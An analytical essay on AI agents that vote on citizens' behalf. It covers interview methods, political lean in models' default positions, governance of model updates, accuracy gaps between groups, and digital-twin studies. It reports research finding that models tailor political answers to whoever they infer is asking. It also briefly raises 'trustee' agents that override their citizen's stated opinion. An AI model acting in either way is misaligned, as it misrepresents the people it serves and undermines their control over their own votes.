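In *Training AI to Govern for Us*, a post from the lab Free Systems, Andrew Hall and his two teaching colleagues describe a 2026 test of the instructions method with Hall's thirty undergraduates. (Stanford GSB's *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy* profiles Hall's lab.) The three first sent the students ten real shareholder proposals and asked for a yes or no on each, without mentioning that the answers would later serve as a test.

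In class, each student talked to an agent about how they would vote. The software saved each student's answers in a text file and copied the file word for word into the instructions of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The model was not fine-tuned. The agents then voted on the original ten proposals. On average, they agreed with their students 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, and two agents matched their students on all ten.

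A coin flip is a weak baseline. If most students voted the same way on a proposal, an agent could beat a coin by giving the popular answer, without any information about its owner. Hall and his colleagues do not report how often that approach would have matched the students' votes. The students may also have changed their minds between the survey and the test, perhaps because of the conversation, in which case some of the disagreements were not errors by the agent.

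The teachers had expected the students to give simple answers to the proposals Claude put to them. Some did something more inventive:

- **Adaptive questioning.** One student began with a paragraph about the issues she cared about, then noticed after about twenty questions that the agent kept returning to them. She asked for ten rapid questions that it expected her to find hard, and got ones on gun control and healthcare. Her agent scored ten out of ten.
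- **Debate.** Another student answered only a few questions, then told Claude to ask about his values and challenge his replies. Claude summarised what it had learned from time to time so that he could respond. This agent also scored ten out of ten.
- **Rules with exceptions.** A student who answered just five questions gave long replies that set out a framework for each subject, the evidence to use and the cases where the framework should not apply. His rule on emissions also covered pollution and deforestation, for example, but not ESG, which he wanted the agent to treat separately.
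- **Self-audit.** One student let Claude choose ten questions, then asked what it had assumed about him and how it would vote on things he hadn't discussed. It suggested a general preference for transparency over restrictions, which he had never stated but thought exactly right.
- **A reading list.** Instead of answering questions, one student had Claude read the Substack newsletters she followed and write a "constitution" for her agent from them.

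Hall and his colleagues think that hard questions and debate are a promising way to train agents, but the test is too small to rank the methods. With ten proposals, one extra correct vote raises an agent's score by ten percentage points. The students also chose their own methods, so the two with perfect scores may have had more predictable opinions. A better test would randomly assign methods to many more people and use proposals they disagree on.

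The profiles could also omit things that a yes-or-no test does not measure. When the class later put the agents into a simulated legislature, one student suspected that her agent had changed sides because she had not given it enough to defend her position under pressure.

### How the interviewer shapes the profile

The student who accepted Claude's suggestion about transparency may have recognised a principle he already held, or he may have adopted one because it sounded good. Hall and his colleagues noticed that Claude sometimes helped students in the class find a principle, while at other times students felt they were letting it think for them. The profile records the principle as the student's own in either case.

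Questions can have the same effect without suggesting an answer. Low and Duys give the example of a parent whose Habermolt agent interviews them about banning social media for under-15s. The parent leans towards a ban if the agent asks how worried they are about children's mental health online, but against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers can do online. Low and Duys offer this as an illustration rather than a measurement, but it is plausible. Both answers could be sincere, because the parent cares about both things, and an agent that asks only one of the questions will miss the conflict and record a settled opinion.

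An interviewer could ask both questions and then have the parent choose. Low and colleagues suggest that interviews should draw on the agent's memory to look for gaps and contradictions with earlier positions. The adaptive questioning and debate in the Stanford class worked similarly, although the students had to ask for them.

Habermolt's agent makes four decisions about its user: which questions to ask, how to read the replies, what to store and when to take part in a deliberation. Suppose the parent says that some limits would probably be sensible. The agent might read this as support for a ban and store it without the "probably". Months later, it might judge that it knows enough to join a deliberation on phones in schools, and argue for a ban there too. No single step looks like a serious error, but the parent never mentioned phones in schools.

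Habermolt lets users read and edit the stored text, so the parent could find the sentence and delete it. But the memory is one continuous document that doesn't link its sentences to the opinions the agent wrote from them, so the parent could not tell from it which opinions the sentence had influenced.

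## Who selects the model, its training data and its default positions

When the parent's agent argues about phones in schools, it starts from a stored sentence about social media, and the base model fills in the rest from its default position, which is the answer it would give with no information about the citizen. An agent that votes on every bill will often rely on the model's defaults in this way.

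Default positions can strongly influence how an agent votes even when it has a profile of its citizen. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) describes a method in which a language model guesses how a user would weigh the features of the available options before the user has chosen anything. On most of the paper's datasets, a guess based only on a description of the task was almost as useful as one that also used information about the person. This suggests that an agent could get a respectable accuracy score while making little use of its citizen's profile, although the paper didn't study votes, and people may disagree more about politics than about the choices it did study.

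A provider could check whether an agent is ignoring a citizen's profile and voting the model's default position by running each vote twice, once with the profile and once without it. If the votes differ, the profile probably changed the result. If they match, either the citizen agrees with the default or the agent ignored the profile, and the provider would have to ask the citizen to find out which.

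### Habermolt's similarity test

When many agents use the same model to fill the same gap in citizens' stated preferences, the vote count can show agreement that no citizen has expressed. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* similarly warns that a model used by a platform to combine people's preferences creates an "artificial consensus" if it confidently produces a result when those preferences are incomplete.

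Low and colleagues looked for signs of this on Habermolt by measuring how similar the opinions in each deliberation were. They compared pairs of opinions using cosine similarity, which measures how close two texts are in meaning and wording and equals 1 for identical texts. The mean similarity was 0.745 for the 766 opinions that Habermolt's own agents wrote without involving the user, and 0.649 for the 33 written after the agent had interviewed its user on the topic.

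In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote alone began with "Technical safety governance is". All but one of the agents had a profile that Low and colleagues count as substantial, but their threshold was only 200 characters, or two or three sentences. Longer profiles did not make opinions more distinctive.

The 107 opinions from agents that users ran themselves had a mean similarity of 0.747, almost the same as those from Habermolt's agents. If a quirk of Gemini caused the similarity, opinions from a wider range of models should have been less alike. Low and colleagues therefore suspect that language models in general tend to produce similar opinions, but they only presume that the users' own agents ran on different models.

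The comparison with interviews is suggestive, but 33 opinions is a very small sample, and the users behind them had chosen to take part in those deliberations, so they may have had stronger or more unusual views than other users. The measure also can't separate style from substance, since two opinions can open with the same words and reach different conclusions. Similarity also isn't always a fault, because people who agree should have agents that agree. A better test would have each user's agent write an opinion on the same question before and after an interview, then ask the user which one they would sign.

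Low and colleagues say the results hint that the model's own view is replacing the user's, but do not establish which of the agent's decisions about its user causes this.

### Where default positions come from

A model can have a default position that no one chose. Developers first train a model to predict text, most of it from the web, and the model picks up the balance of opinion in that text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured this balance for three small models whose training data is public. They drew random samples of documents and used two larger language models to label each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

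Only about 5% of the documents in this first stage of training took a political side. Among those, there were between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, depending on the dataset. The labelling missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

Developers then train the model on example conversations and on pairs of answers marked as better or worse. OLMo 3 was the only model whose data from this stage was available. The imbalance was greater at this stage, at 6.28 to one in the example conversations and 4.46 to one in the pairs, but political documents were rarer, at about 2.5%. Developers select the examples, decide who or what rates the answers, and write the rating guidelines.

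Ceron and colleagues also compared the stances in the training data with the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. Across eight policy areas, the correlation was 0.88, and most of the models already showed this pattern before the later training. This is strong evidence that training data and default positions are related. It doesn't prove that changing the data would change the defaults, because the researchers did not retrain a model on different text.

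Developers also write rules for how their models handle political subjects. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) commits the company to keeping ChatGPT objective by default. This principle is set out in OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes rewarding the model in training for answers that fit written character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Anthropic also puts rules in the system prompt, the instructions its chatbot receives before every conversation, and updates them regularly.

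These rules suit a chatbot, which can describe both sides of an argument without choosing one. A voting agent has to answer yes or no unless its provider lets it abstain. The provider usually connects to the model directly and writes its own system prompt, and Anthropic does not require customers who do this to follow its standards on even-handedness. The developer's training therefore still affects the agent, but the provider decides what to tell the model about politics.

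### Political lean in recent models

A model can treat both sides fairly in conversation and still lean one way when it has to choose. Anthropic tested fairness in conversation by giving models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives and having Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether the answers were equally helpful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself scored 94% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89%. But *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) gave both models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of fixed statements, and each scored between -1.10 and -1.18 on a scale from -2 (left) to 2 (right).

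All six models in the study leaned left. On the 500 American survey questions that most divided the parties, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans 70–77% of the time. That share fell to 14–43% when each question began with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", and rose to 85–93% when the person asking was introduced as a progressive Democrat.

Törnberg and Schimmel attribute this to models adapting their answers to whoever they infer is asking. Even when the question said nothing about the person asking, the models picked the Democratic option 75% of the time as the answer that person wanted to hear. Developers may have encouraged this by training models on human ratings, since people tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

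A single word in a voting agent's profile can therefore change many defaults at once. If the profile says "Republican", the model may fill every gap with what it expects a Republican to think, which will often be right but will misrepresent a Republican who disagrees with the party on a particular bill. If the profile doesn't mention a party, the model may fill the gaps with answers closer to the Democratic side. However, the experiment's prompts described the person who was asking for the model's view, and an instruction to vote on someone's behalf may have a different effect.

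In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) tested models on a task closer to an agent's. They had models with no profile vote for or against thousands of real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments, then compared the models' votes with each party's. To reduce the influence of persuasive language, they showed the models only the part of each motion that proposed an action.

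The models generally voted most like centre-left and centrist parties, and least like conservative and far-right ones, but this varied by subject and country. In the Netherlands, the models resembled progressive parties on economic questions, but moderate or mildly traditional parties, such as the Christian Democrats, on social and cultural ones. In Norway, they were closer to the main progressive parties overall. These models were small or old, and Törnberg and Schimmel used the leading models of 2025, so a provider would have to measure the default positions of its current model.

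### One update can move many votes

In July 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok. The changes included an instruction to be "politically incorrect", according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Fortune (2025) reported that users noticed a shift to the right, and the New York Times measured the shift by comparing Grok's answers to 41 political questions over time.

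According to the Times, quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right by 11 July, mainly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. So a company that edits a prompt to change a model's politics may not get the change it wanted.

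These edits affected the public version of Grok on X. A voting agent that connects to a model directly would not receive them, but its provider could make a similar edit, replace the model or accept a new version from the developer. Suppose 100,000 citizens have agents on the same model, and 20,000 of their profiles contain nothing relevant to a bill. If an update changes the model's default on that bill from yes to no and those agents follow it, 20,000 votes switch from yes to no, and the margin moves by 40,000 although no citizen has changed their mind.

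Separate mistakes by individual agents would partly cancel out, but mistakes from a shared default all push votes in the same direction. They are also hard for citizens to notice, because an update that changes the default leaves their profiles unchanged. Citizens may have accepted terms of service that allow updates, but this is weak evidence that they agreed to a different vote on a particular bill.

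A provider can reduce this risk by keeping one model version throughout a voting period and rerunning past votes on a new version before switching. It could then consult the citizens whose votes would have changed. The provider can do this only while the developer keeps the old version available, and Habermolt's agents run on a preview version of a Google model.

Outsiders can also put pressure on a model's default positions. Fortune (2025) reported in November that American AI companies had to deal with new Trump administration procurement rules when accusations of bias had become a business risk. If a government uses its purchasing power to influence a model's politics, and citizens' agents use that model to vote on the government's bills, the government gains some influence over its own electorate, even if the procurement rules don't mention voting.

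### Remedies and their costs

Disclosure would at least let outsiders study where the defaults come from. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. Publishing a summary is less risky for a developer than publishing the data itself, which could expose commercial secrets and invite copyright claims. But a list of sources does not show their political balance, which Ceron and colleagues could measure only because they had the documents. Even with the full data, a citizen could not tell how an agent will vote on fishing quotas. Testing the agent's votes would show this more directly, so disclosure is more useful to researchers and auditors than to voters.

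A provider can also declare a leaning. Blockful, a developer of governance tools, did this for ENS DAO, which governs a service that gives blockchain addresses readable names. *Exploring AI Potential in DAO Governance* describes delegates that each have a published "bias prompt". One, pg.aidelegates.eth, has instructions to strongly favour funding for open-source public goods that benefit the ENS ecosystem. For each proposal, the agent reads this prompt and the DAO's constitution, votes yes or no, and gives its reason. Members can choose between delegates or write a prompt for a new one.

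This approach costs little, and a member can see the delegate's priorities before giving it any voting power. But the delegate is more like a single-issue party than a personal representative. On a proposal unrelated to public goods, it still relies on the base model's defaults, which the published prompt does not describe. Members also had to trust that Blockful was using the prompt it had published, because the agents ran on its own servers. Blockful listed verifiable AI models as a likely future improvement.

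Even if citizens can choose the base model, the available models may have similar defaults. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to respond to 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries, and discarded cases where a model contradicted itself across different versions of the question. Most models supported posts from Ukrainian politicians and opposed those from Russia's ruling party. Ceron and colleagues found very similar political stances in training datasets assembled by different developers.

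Offering a choice of models is more useful for limiting the effect of updates. If citizens were spread evenly over four models, an update to one would reach only a quarter of the agents. The provider would have to test and support several models, and citizens would need a reason to pick different ones. Most would probably keep whichever model the provider preselected. Public bodies that buy such systems may also have little choice. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* warns that a lack of skills leads them to outsource AI tools and become locked in to a supplier.

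A publicly funded open model, such as the one Switzerland's public universities have built, called Apertus, would reduce dependence on companies. Anyone with a copy of an open model can keep running the same version, so a developer can't change it remotely before a vote. But public funding doesn't guarantee different default positions. Ceron and colleagues note that Apertus shares two large datasets with OLMo 3, whose main dataset contained 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The public would also have to pay for training and for the computers that run the agents, and might get a model weaker than the best commercial ones. If the government controlled the budget, it would have some power over the model that voted on its own bills.

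A citizens' panel could write the rules instead. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for a model to follow. Anthropic removed duplicates, edited the principles slightly and trained a research model on them. It later used one of the principles in training a model it released to the public.

A panel would struggle to justify giving every agent the same default on abortion or taxes, because the agents of people who disagree would then vote for the panel's view. It could more easily decide what an agent should do when a person's profile doesn't cover an issue, such as abstain or ask the person. The drawbacks are that the panel has to spend time on this and that, if the rule is to abstain, fewer votes are cast.

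*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) argues that individuals should make most decisions about their own use of AI, except those that affect third parties or society as a whole. A citizen's choice of model for a voting agent fits this exception well, because the agent's vote helps decide laws that everyone has to obey. The paper also points out that switching between AI systems is often difficult.

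### Who holds the decision

Ovadya and colleagues propose "Democracy Levels", a scale modelled on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars. It grades how much power an organisation has transferred to a democratic process in a particular area. The last column of the table applies each level to a provider that wants to replace the base model of its voting agents.

| Level | Role of the democratic process | When the provider wants a new base model |
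|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The provider decides alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision | The provider may consult a citizens' panel and interprets its advice as it likes |
| L2 | Specifies a decision that takes effect by default | The panel writes the conditions for the change, which the provider can amend or veto only by a procedure set in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The provider must follow the panel's decision if it is feasible |
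| L4 | Starts automatically and makes a binding decision | Any proposed change of model triggers a panel |
| L5 | Also governs the process itself | Citizens' institutions decide when panels meet and how they work |

On this scale, Blockful's delegates and Habermolt's own agents are at L0 because the provider picks the model. Habermolt users who connect their own agent can pick another model, but that individual choice gives other users no say. Ovadya and colleagues say Collective Constitutional AI is arguably at L1, since Anthropic decided what to do with the public's principles. It would have reached L2 if Anthropic had committed in advance to a procedure for accepting or rejecting them.

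A high level is not enough to make a decision democratic. Meta's Oversight Board makes regular binding decisions about individual posts, which puts it at L4, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums are meant to be representative but only inform its policies, so they are at L1. Ovadya and colleagues also warn against moving up the levels too quickly, because a badly informed or easily manipulated panel could bind a provider to a poor decision.

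Lavi's proposal would require a transfer of power at the top of this scale. She calls the transfer almost paradoxical, because whoever set up the system would have to give up power to it, so citizens would need to elect leaders who don't want power. The same problem applies to providers, because control over the defaults of millions of voting agents is valuable, and a company would have to give it up.

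Lavi finds some hope in open-source technology, which lets people build agents without depending on the largest companies. A legislature would still have to agree to count the agents' votes. Ovadya and colleagues argue that companies may benefit from sharing power, because losing public trust or being forced to reorganise would be worse for them. That is a good reason for a company to consult the public but a weaker reason to give up its veto, because consultation alone may earn much of that trust.

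The paradox is less severe in a DAO, where members already have the formal power to set the rules. They could adopt a rule that any change of base model needs their approval, and do so before they allow the first agent to vote, while the provider still needs their permission to operate. If a few people own most of the tokens, however, those few would decide whether to approve a change.

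## How accurately agents vote, and for whom they err

If a DAO's members have to approve each new base model, they will want to know how well agents running on it vote. An agent's fidelity to one citizen is the share of votes it casts as that citizen would have. Fidelity to a whole electorate is how close the agents' vote total comes to what it would have been if the citizens had voted themselves.

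The total can be right while many individual votes are wrong. Suppose 52% of citizens support a proposal, and a provider ignores their profiles and picks 52% of agents at random to vote yes. The total would be correct, but about half of the agents would vote against what their own citizens want.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that closely predicts the overall distribution of a population's survey answers, although its developers used no interviews or individual training records. On new questions from survey series that the training had covered, about 4.5% of the predicted answers would have to change to match the real distribution.

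### How unequal errors reverse a result

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 citizens, 520 support a proposal and 480 oppose it. The table compares agents that are equally accurate for both sides with agents that are somewhat more accurate for opponents.

| | Right for 80% of both sides | Right for 75% of supporters and 85% of opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters whose agents vote yes | 416 | 390 |
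| Opponents whose agents vote yes | 96 | 72 |
| Reported support | 51.2% | 46.2% |
| Citizens whose agents vote wrongly | 200 | 202 |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

With equal accuracy, most of the mistakes cancel out. The proposal loses votes from 104 supporters and gains votes from 96 opponents, a net loss of eight. With unequal accuracy, the proposal fails, although only two more citizens get the wrong vote than with equal accuracy. A provider could advertise either system as having "80% accuracy".

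The general rule is short. If $s$ is the true support, $a$ the agents' accuracy for supporters and $b$ their accuracy for opponents, then the reported support is

$$r = sa + (1-s)(1-b)$$

When $a$ and $b$ are equal, the reported lead is the true lead multiplied by $2a-1$. At 80% accuracy, the reported lead is 60% of the true one, and the same side stays ahead unless chance errors reverse the result in a small electorate. If the two rates average 80% but differ by just 2.4 percentage points, 52% support can become a tie.

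A default position in the base model could easily produce such a gap. Suppose the profiles let agents vote correctly for 60% of citizens on each side, and the agents guess for the rest, voting no five times out of eight. They will then be right for 75% of supporters and 85% of opponents, as in the table. Agents on Habermolt express similar opinions, which is a reason to expect their guesses to lean one way.

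A pollster who knew both accuracy rates could solve the equation for $s$ and recover the true 52%. An election authority could do the same, but it would replace a count of ballots with an estimate. It would also need the rates for that particular proposal, which it could get only by asking a large sample of citizens how they would vote.

### Judging an agent by the outcome

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) define fidelity differently, by the outcome the group reaches. They consider a representative faithful if that outcome is worth as much to the participants, on average, when the agent takes part as when the person does.

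They consider exact imitation too strict a standard because an agent can phrase a point differently from its owner without affecting the decision. They also consider it too lax, because small differences in what an agent says can add up over several rounds of discussion, even if each reply looks like something the owner might have written.

In an ordinary referendum, an agent that always voted against its owner would meet this definition if everyone else voted in person, because one ballot among thousands almost never changes the result. Jarrett and colleagues partly avoid this problem by requiring equivalent outcomes under every decision procedure in a chosen set, and by allowing agents to replace several people at once. The strictness of the standard then depends on which procedures are in the set. For voting, it works better as a test of the whole count than as a replacement for checking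 each citizen's vote.

Researchers at Google DeepMind used discussions among 2,290 people in the United Kingdom, in groups of three to five. Each participant wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to tax large fortunes. An AI mediator drafted a statement that the group might agree on, the participants criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers fine-tuned two language models to write the criticism in a participant's place. They tested the models on 462 people whose contributions and discussion questions were not used in training.

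When the fine-tuned models replaced one participant or the whole group, the participants' estimated agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all. Models without this training lowered it significantly. In a separate measure, another language model judged whether the revised statement was as good as the original. This measure barely distinguished good agents from bad ones when an agent replaced only one participant, probably because the mediator tends to disregard outlying criticism. The differences became clear only when agents replaced everyone.

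One participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger fine-tuned model included that warning in its criticism of the draft. The smaller one produced only agreement and praise for how well the draft captured the nuances. A yes-or-no test would score both as correct, even though the smaller model left out the participant's main concern.

The agents did best when their instructions included the person's opinions and criticisms on other questions. Adding demographics made little difference. Agents given only demographics, or only scores for how strongly the person agreed with other proposals, did much worse.

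These results are limited evidence about voting, because every agent also received the participant's written opinion on the question under discussion and so never had to work out a view on a new subject. Language models, not the participants, judged the results. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement is the strongest test of a representative, and they intend their agents to simulate decisions, not to replace people in making them.

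### The Brazilian experiment

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested something closer to a vote. They used 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, which the 267 Brazilian volunteers made (about 33 each) on the website Brazucracia during the 2022 presidential election. The policies came mainly from the programmes of Lula and Jair Bolsonaro, although a full list attributes seven of the 67 to a third candidate, Ciro Gomes.

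The researchers fine-tuned six models on half of the participants and tested them on the other half. A training example might describe a 26-year-old liberal man with a master's degree in Rio de Janeiro who preferred curbing tax evasion to expanding privatisation. For each person in the test half, the model received the same sort of demographic description and predicted that person's choices. It was given none of those choices to learn from, so the test measured how well demographics predict a stranger's preferences, although the researchers describe their project as building personalised digital twins.

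Llama-2, a small open model from Meta, was right 76.7% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral and Falcon scored between 69% and 71%. Random guessing would have scored 50%. These models are now far out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

The comparison with a party-line rule is more informative. The rule assumes that left-wing voters always pick Lula's policies and conservatives always pick Bolsonaro's. The researchers compared each model with the rule on four kinds of choice, and the models did better in 21 of the 24 comparisons. For example, when left-wing participants chose a policy of Lula's, every model predicted it at least 80% of the time, compared with 71% for the rule. The models also correctly predicted 65–77% of choices between two policies of the same candidate, where the rule can't make a prediction.

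All three exceptions involved left-wing participants choosing one of Bolsonaro's policies. Citizens who depart from their side's usual position have the most to gain from a personal agent, but half of the models predicted those choices worse than a rule based only on ideology. A tougher comparison would also have included a rule that always picks the policy that was more popular among the participants used for training.

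Gudiño and colleagues then tested the models on the whole group. They calculated each policy's win rate, the share of its pairings that it won, first from a small sample of participants and then from all 267. With a 5% sample (about 13 people), the squared correlation between the two sets of win rates was about 30%. It rose to about 75% when a model trained on the same sample added predictions for some of the remaining participants. With a 25% sample, the models added only seven to ten percentage points. The estimates improved further when GPT-3.5 Turbo also learned some of each person's own choices.

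This is a large gain for very small samples, but a squared correlation of 75% still allows large errors on individual policies, so a close vote could go the wrong way. The 267 volunteers were also not a representative sample of Brazilians, and the researchers make no claim about the whole country.

Some predictions also depended on which policy came first in the question. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Falcon gave the same answer in both orders more than 70% of the time, but the other models did not reach that level despite similar accuracy. An agent like this could change a citizen's vote because the ballot listed the options in a different order.

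Gudiño's thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, reprints the experiment and adds a discussion of its policy implications. Its main new argument about individuals is that designers should ask for whom an agent is accurate, and under which political conditions, before deciding whether to delegate to it. Gudiño also suggests that a designer who only wants to estimate a population's preferences can often use limited demographic data instead of a detailed profile of everyone. This would protect privacy, but the output would be an estimate of public opinion that doesn't contain any individual citizen's vote.

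### Interviews and large digital-twin studies

Later tests gave models much more information about each person. Their headline figures are often above 80%, partly because researchers divide the agent's accuracy by the accuracy with which people repeat their own answers two weeks later, as *Synthetic Personalities* explains. A score of 100% means that the agent matched a person's answers as well as the person did on the second attempt. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which introduced the dataset of that name, reports 87% on this scale, from an accuracy of about 72% before the division.

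The adjustment is fair because no agent could perfectly predict answers that people change. But it also raises the scores of methods that make little or no use of a person's views. The next table applies the adjustment to the results of Park and colleagues, whose participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers.

| What the prediction uses | Share of answers matched | Divided by people's own consistency |
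|---|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

A method that gives everyone the same answer reaches 75% on this scale, so 87% is further from perfect than it sounds. The interview still adds a great deal. For an actual vote, the middle column matters more, because a citizen who changes their mind before election day wants the agent to cast the new vote, and the vote count isn't adjusted for inconsistency.

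*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* found that a short demographic description helped digital twins almost as much as a person's full record. Twins with the full record scored 0.748 on average, while twins with only 14 demographic facts, including party and ideology, scored 0.746, a difference that was not statistically significant. A model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

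The two studies' results probably differ because Park and colleagues tested their agents on questions close to what the profiles covered, whereas *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* tested predictions outside the range of the original data. A new bill can fall into either case, depending on whether the citizen's profile covers its subject.

The 62% score for the Stanford students' agents also came from proposals their conversations had not necessarily covered. None of these figures necessarily applies to a referendum, because questions vary so much in difficulty. Predicting a vote that 90% of citizens will cast the same way is easy, and an agent can get a high average from such votes while doing badly on the close ones.

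### Whether agents change their minds as people do

A citizen may hear a good argument the week before a vote and change sides. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 341 digital twins would reproduce such changes. In the original study, people rated how much they believed a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel, saw other participants' ratings, and could then revise their own. The researchers gave twelve models each person's demographics and personality traits and took them through the same steps.

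The twins' initial beliefs only weakly matched those of the people they represented. The best correlation between a model's initial ratings and people's was 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match. The models then changed their ratings more than people did, and the changes only weakly matched each person's own.

The models also conformed more than the humans did. Among the humans, the correlation between how far others' views differed from their own and how much they changed their views was about 0.32. It was higher in eleven of the twelve models, significantly so in eight, and reached 0.55 in one. Larger models were not consistently better.

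Models that reason before answering tended to disagree with the statements in the study, possibly because two thirds of the statements were false. Skill at spotting false statements makes a model worse at imitating people who believe them.

The twins had little detail in their profiles and ran only on open models, so a stronger model given a long interview with the citizen might do better. Even so, the result is a warning for platforms where agents discuss a proposal before voting. If agents give way more easily than their citizens would, they can reach an agreement that the citizens would have resisted. A provider could reduce this risk by recording each agent's vote before and after the discussion and asking the citizen to approve any change.

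### Whose votes the agents get wrong

In the Brazilian experiment, all six models predicted the choices of liberals better than those of conservatives and centrists, and the choices of college-educated people better than those of people without a degree. Three models were slightly better for younger participants. Three predicted women's choices better and two predicted men's better, so there was no consistent difference by sex.

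The gap remained when Gudiño and colleagues retrained the models on equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, so the larger number of liberals among the volunteers doesn't explain it. The models may have learned more about liberal opinion from their original training data. Or the liberal participants may have agreed with one another more, which would make "liberal" a better clue to someone's choices than "conservative". Better models might fix the first problem, but fixing the second would require information about each individual conservative.

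Brazucracia's questionnaire had no questions about income or ethnicity, so the experiment can't show whether poorer people or minorities fared worse. Gudiño and colleagues warn that models may have limited ability to represent groups that produce little of the text used in training, such as remote Indigenous communities that are not online. *Twin-2K-500* leaves open whether its twins reflect the full range of political views.

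The gaps don't always favour the same people. According to Gudiño and colleagues, earlier research by Santurkar and others found that models reproduced the opinions of young, low-income moderates without a high-school education more accurately. That is almost the reverse of the Brazilian result on education. To know which groups its agents will misrepresent, a provider would therefore have to measure the gap for its own model and electorate.

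Lower accuracy for a group changes the vote total mainly when that group votes differently from everyone else. If agents make more mistakes for citizens without a degree, but education is unrelated to opinions on a bill, the extra mistakes may largely cancel out. Those citizens still have less of a say, because more of their votes go to the wrong side. Mistakes that are more common for one ideological group are unlikely to cancel out, since conservatives and liberals disagree on many bills. If agents are less accurate for conservatives, a bill that conservatives support will tend to lose more votes to error than it gains.

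A similar imbalance appears in the thesis's work on Swiss parties. Agents representing individual lawmakers deliberated to write a statement for their party. These statements often covered more of the range of opinion within a party than its official communications did, but mostly in left and centre parties. The agents drew on lawmakers' public records rather than demographics, so richer information does not automatically remove the political imbalance.

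### Testing agents before they vote

*The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, proposes a standard way to assess how accurately language models represent the views of different demographic groups. The organisation worries about systems that are "accurate enough to be persuasive, but unrepresentative enough to fail us". eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* describes the framework as still in development.

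A test for voting agents has to compare each agent with its own citizen, as well as measuring accuracy by group. Testing by group would show whether a model represents rural voters badly, but a model could reproduce the spread of rural opinion perfectly and still assign the opinions to the wrong people.

The citizens in such a test should vote on real proposals without seeing their agents' answers. The proposals should include subjects missing from the profiles and questions that divide the electorate closely. Testers should also predict the same votes with no profile, with demographics alone, and by always choosing the most popular answer. Collecting long interviews isn't justified unless the agents are more accurate than these baselines. Some citizens should vote again two weeks later, to show how much of the disagreement between citizens and agents comes from people changing their answers.

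The results should give separate accuracy rates for supporters and opponents of each proposal, and for groups defined by party, income, education and minority status. If agents are 80% accurate, a test needs about 2,100 citizens on each side to measure the accuracy gap between supporters and opponents to within 2.4 percentage points, the gap that would turn a 52% majority into a tie. A test with a few hundred people could reveal serious failures, but it would be too small to certify agents for a close referendum.

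Testers should also swap the order of the options, reword the proposals without changing their meaning, and count how often the agent's vote changes. If agents can abstain or consult the citizen, the report should state how often they do so for each group. Otherwise, an agent could be highly accurate by voting only on behalf of citizens who are easy to predict and leaving everyone else to vote for themselves or not at all.

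Finally, the testers should count all the agents' votes under the real election's voting rule and compare the result with the result of the citizens' own votes. This applies Jarrett and colleagues' standard to the whole electorate. Agents that are right 80% of the time might be good enough for an advisory poll in which 70% of citizens favour one side, but they should not decide a vote that is likely to be close unless the provider can show that their mistakes fall almost equally on both sides.

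## Whether the agent should follow a citizen's opinions or interests

The tests described so far count an agent's vote as correct if the citizen would have voted the same way. They treat the agent as a delegate, who votes as the represented person would. A trustee instead votes for what they judge to be best for that person. An agent built as a trustee may therefore deliberately vote against its citizen's opinion, and these tests would count that vote as an error.

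The politician and philosopher Edmund Burke made the classic argument for trustees in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* on 3 November 1774, when the city elected him to the British Parliament. His colleague had just told the voters that their instructions should bind their representatives. Burke replied that he owed them his judgment as well as his hard work, and would betray them if he sacrificed that judgment to their opinion. He thought lawmaking was a matter of reason, so it made no sense for people to decide before the discussion, perhaps three hundred miles from those who heard the arguments.

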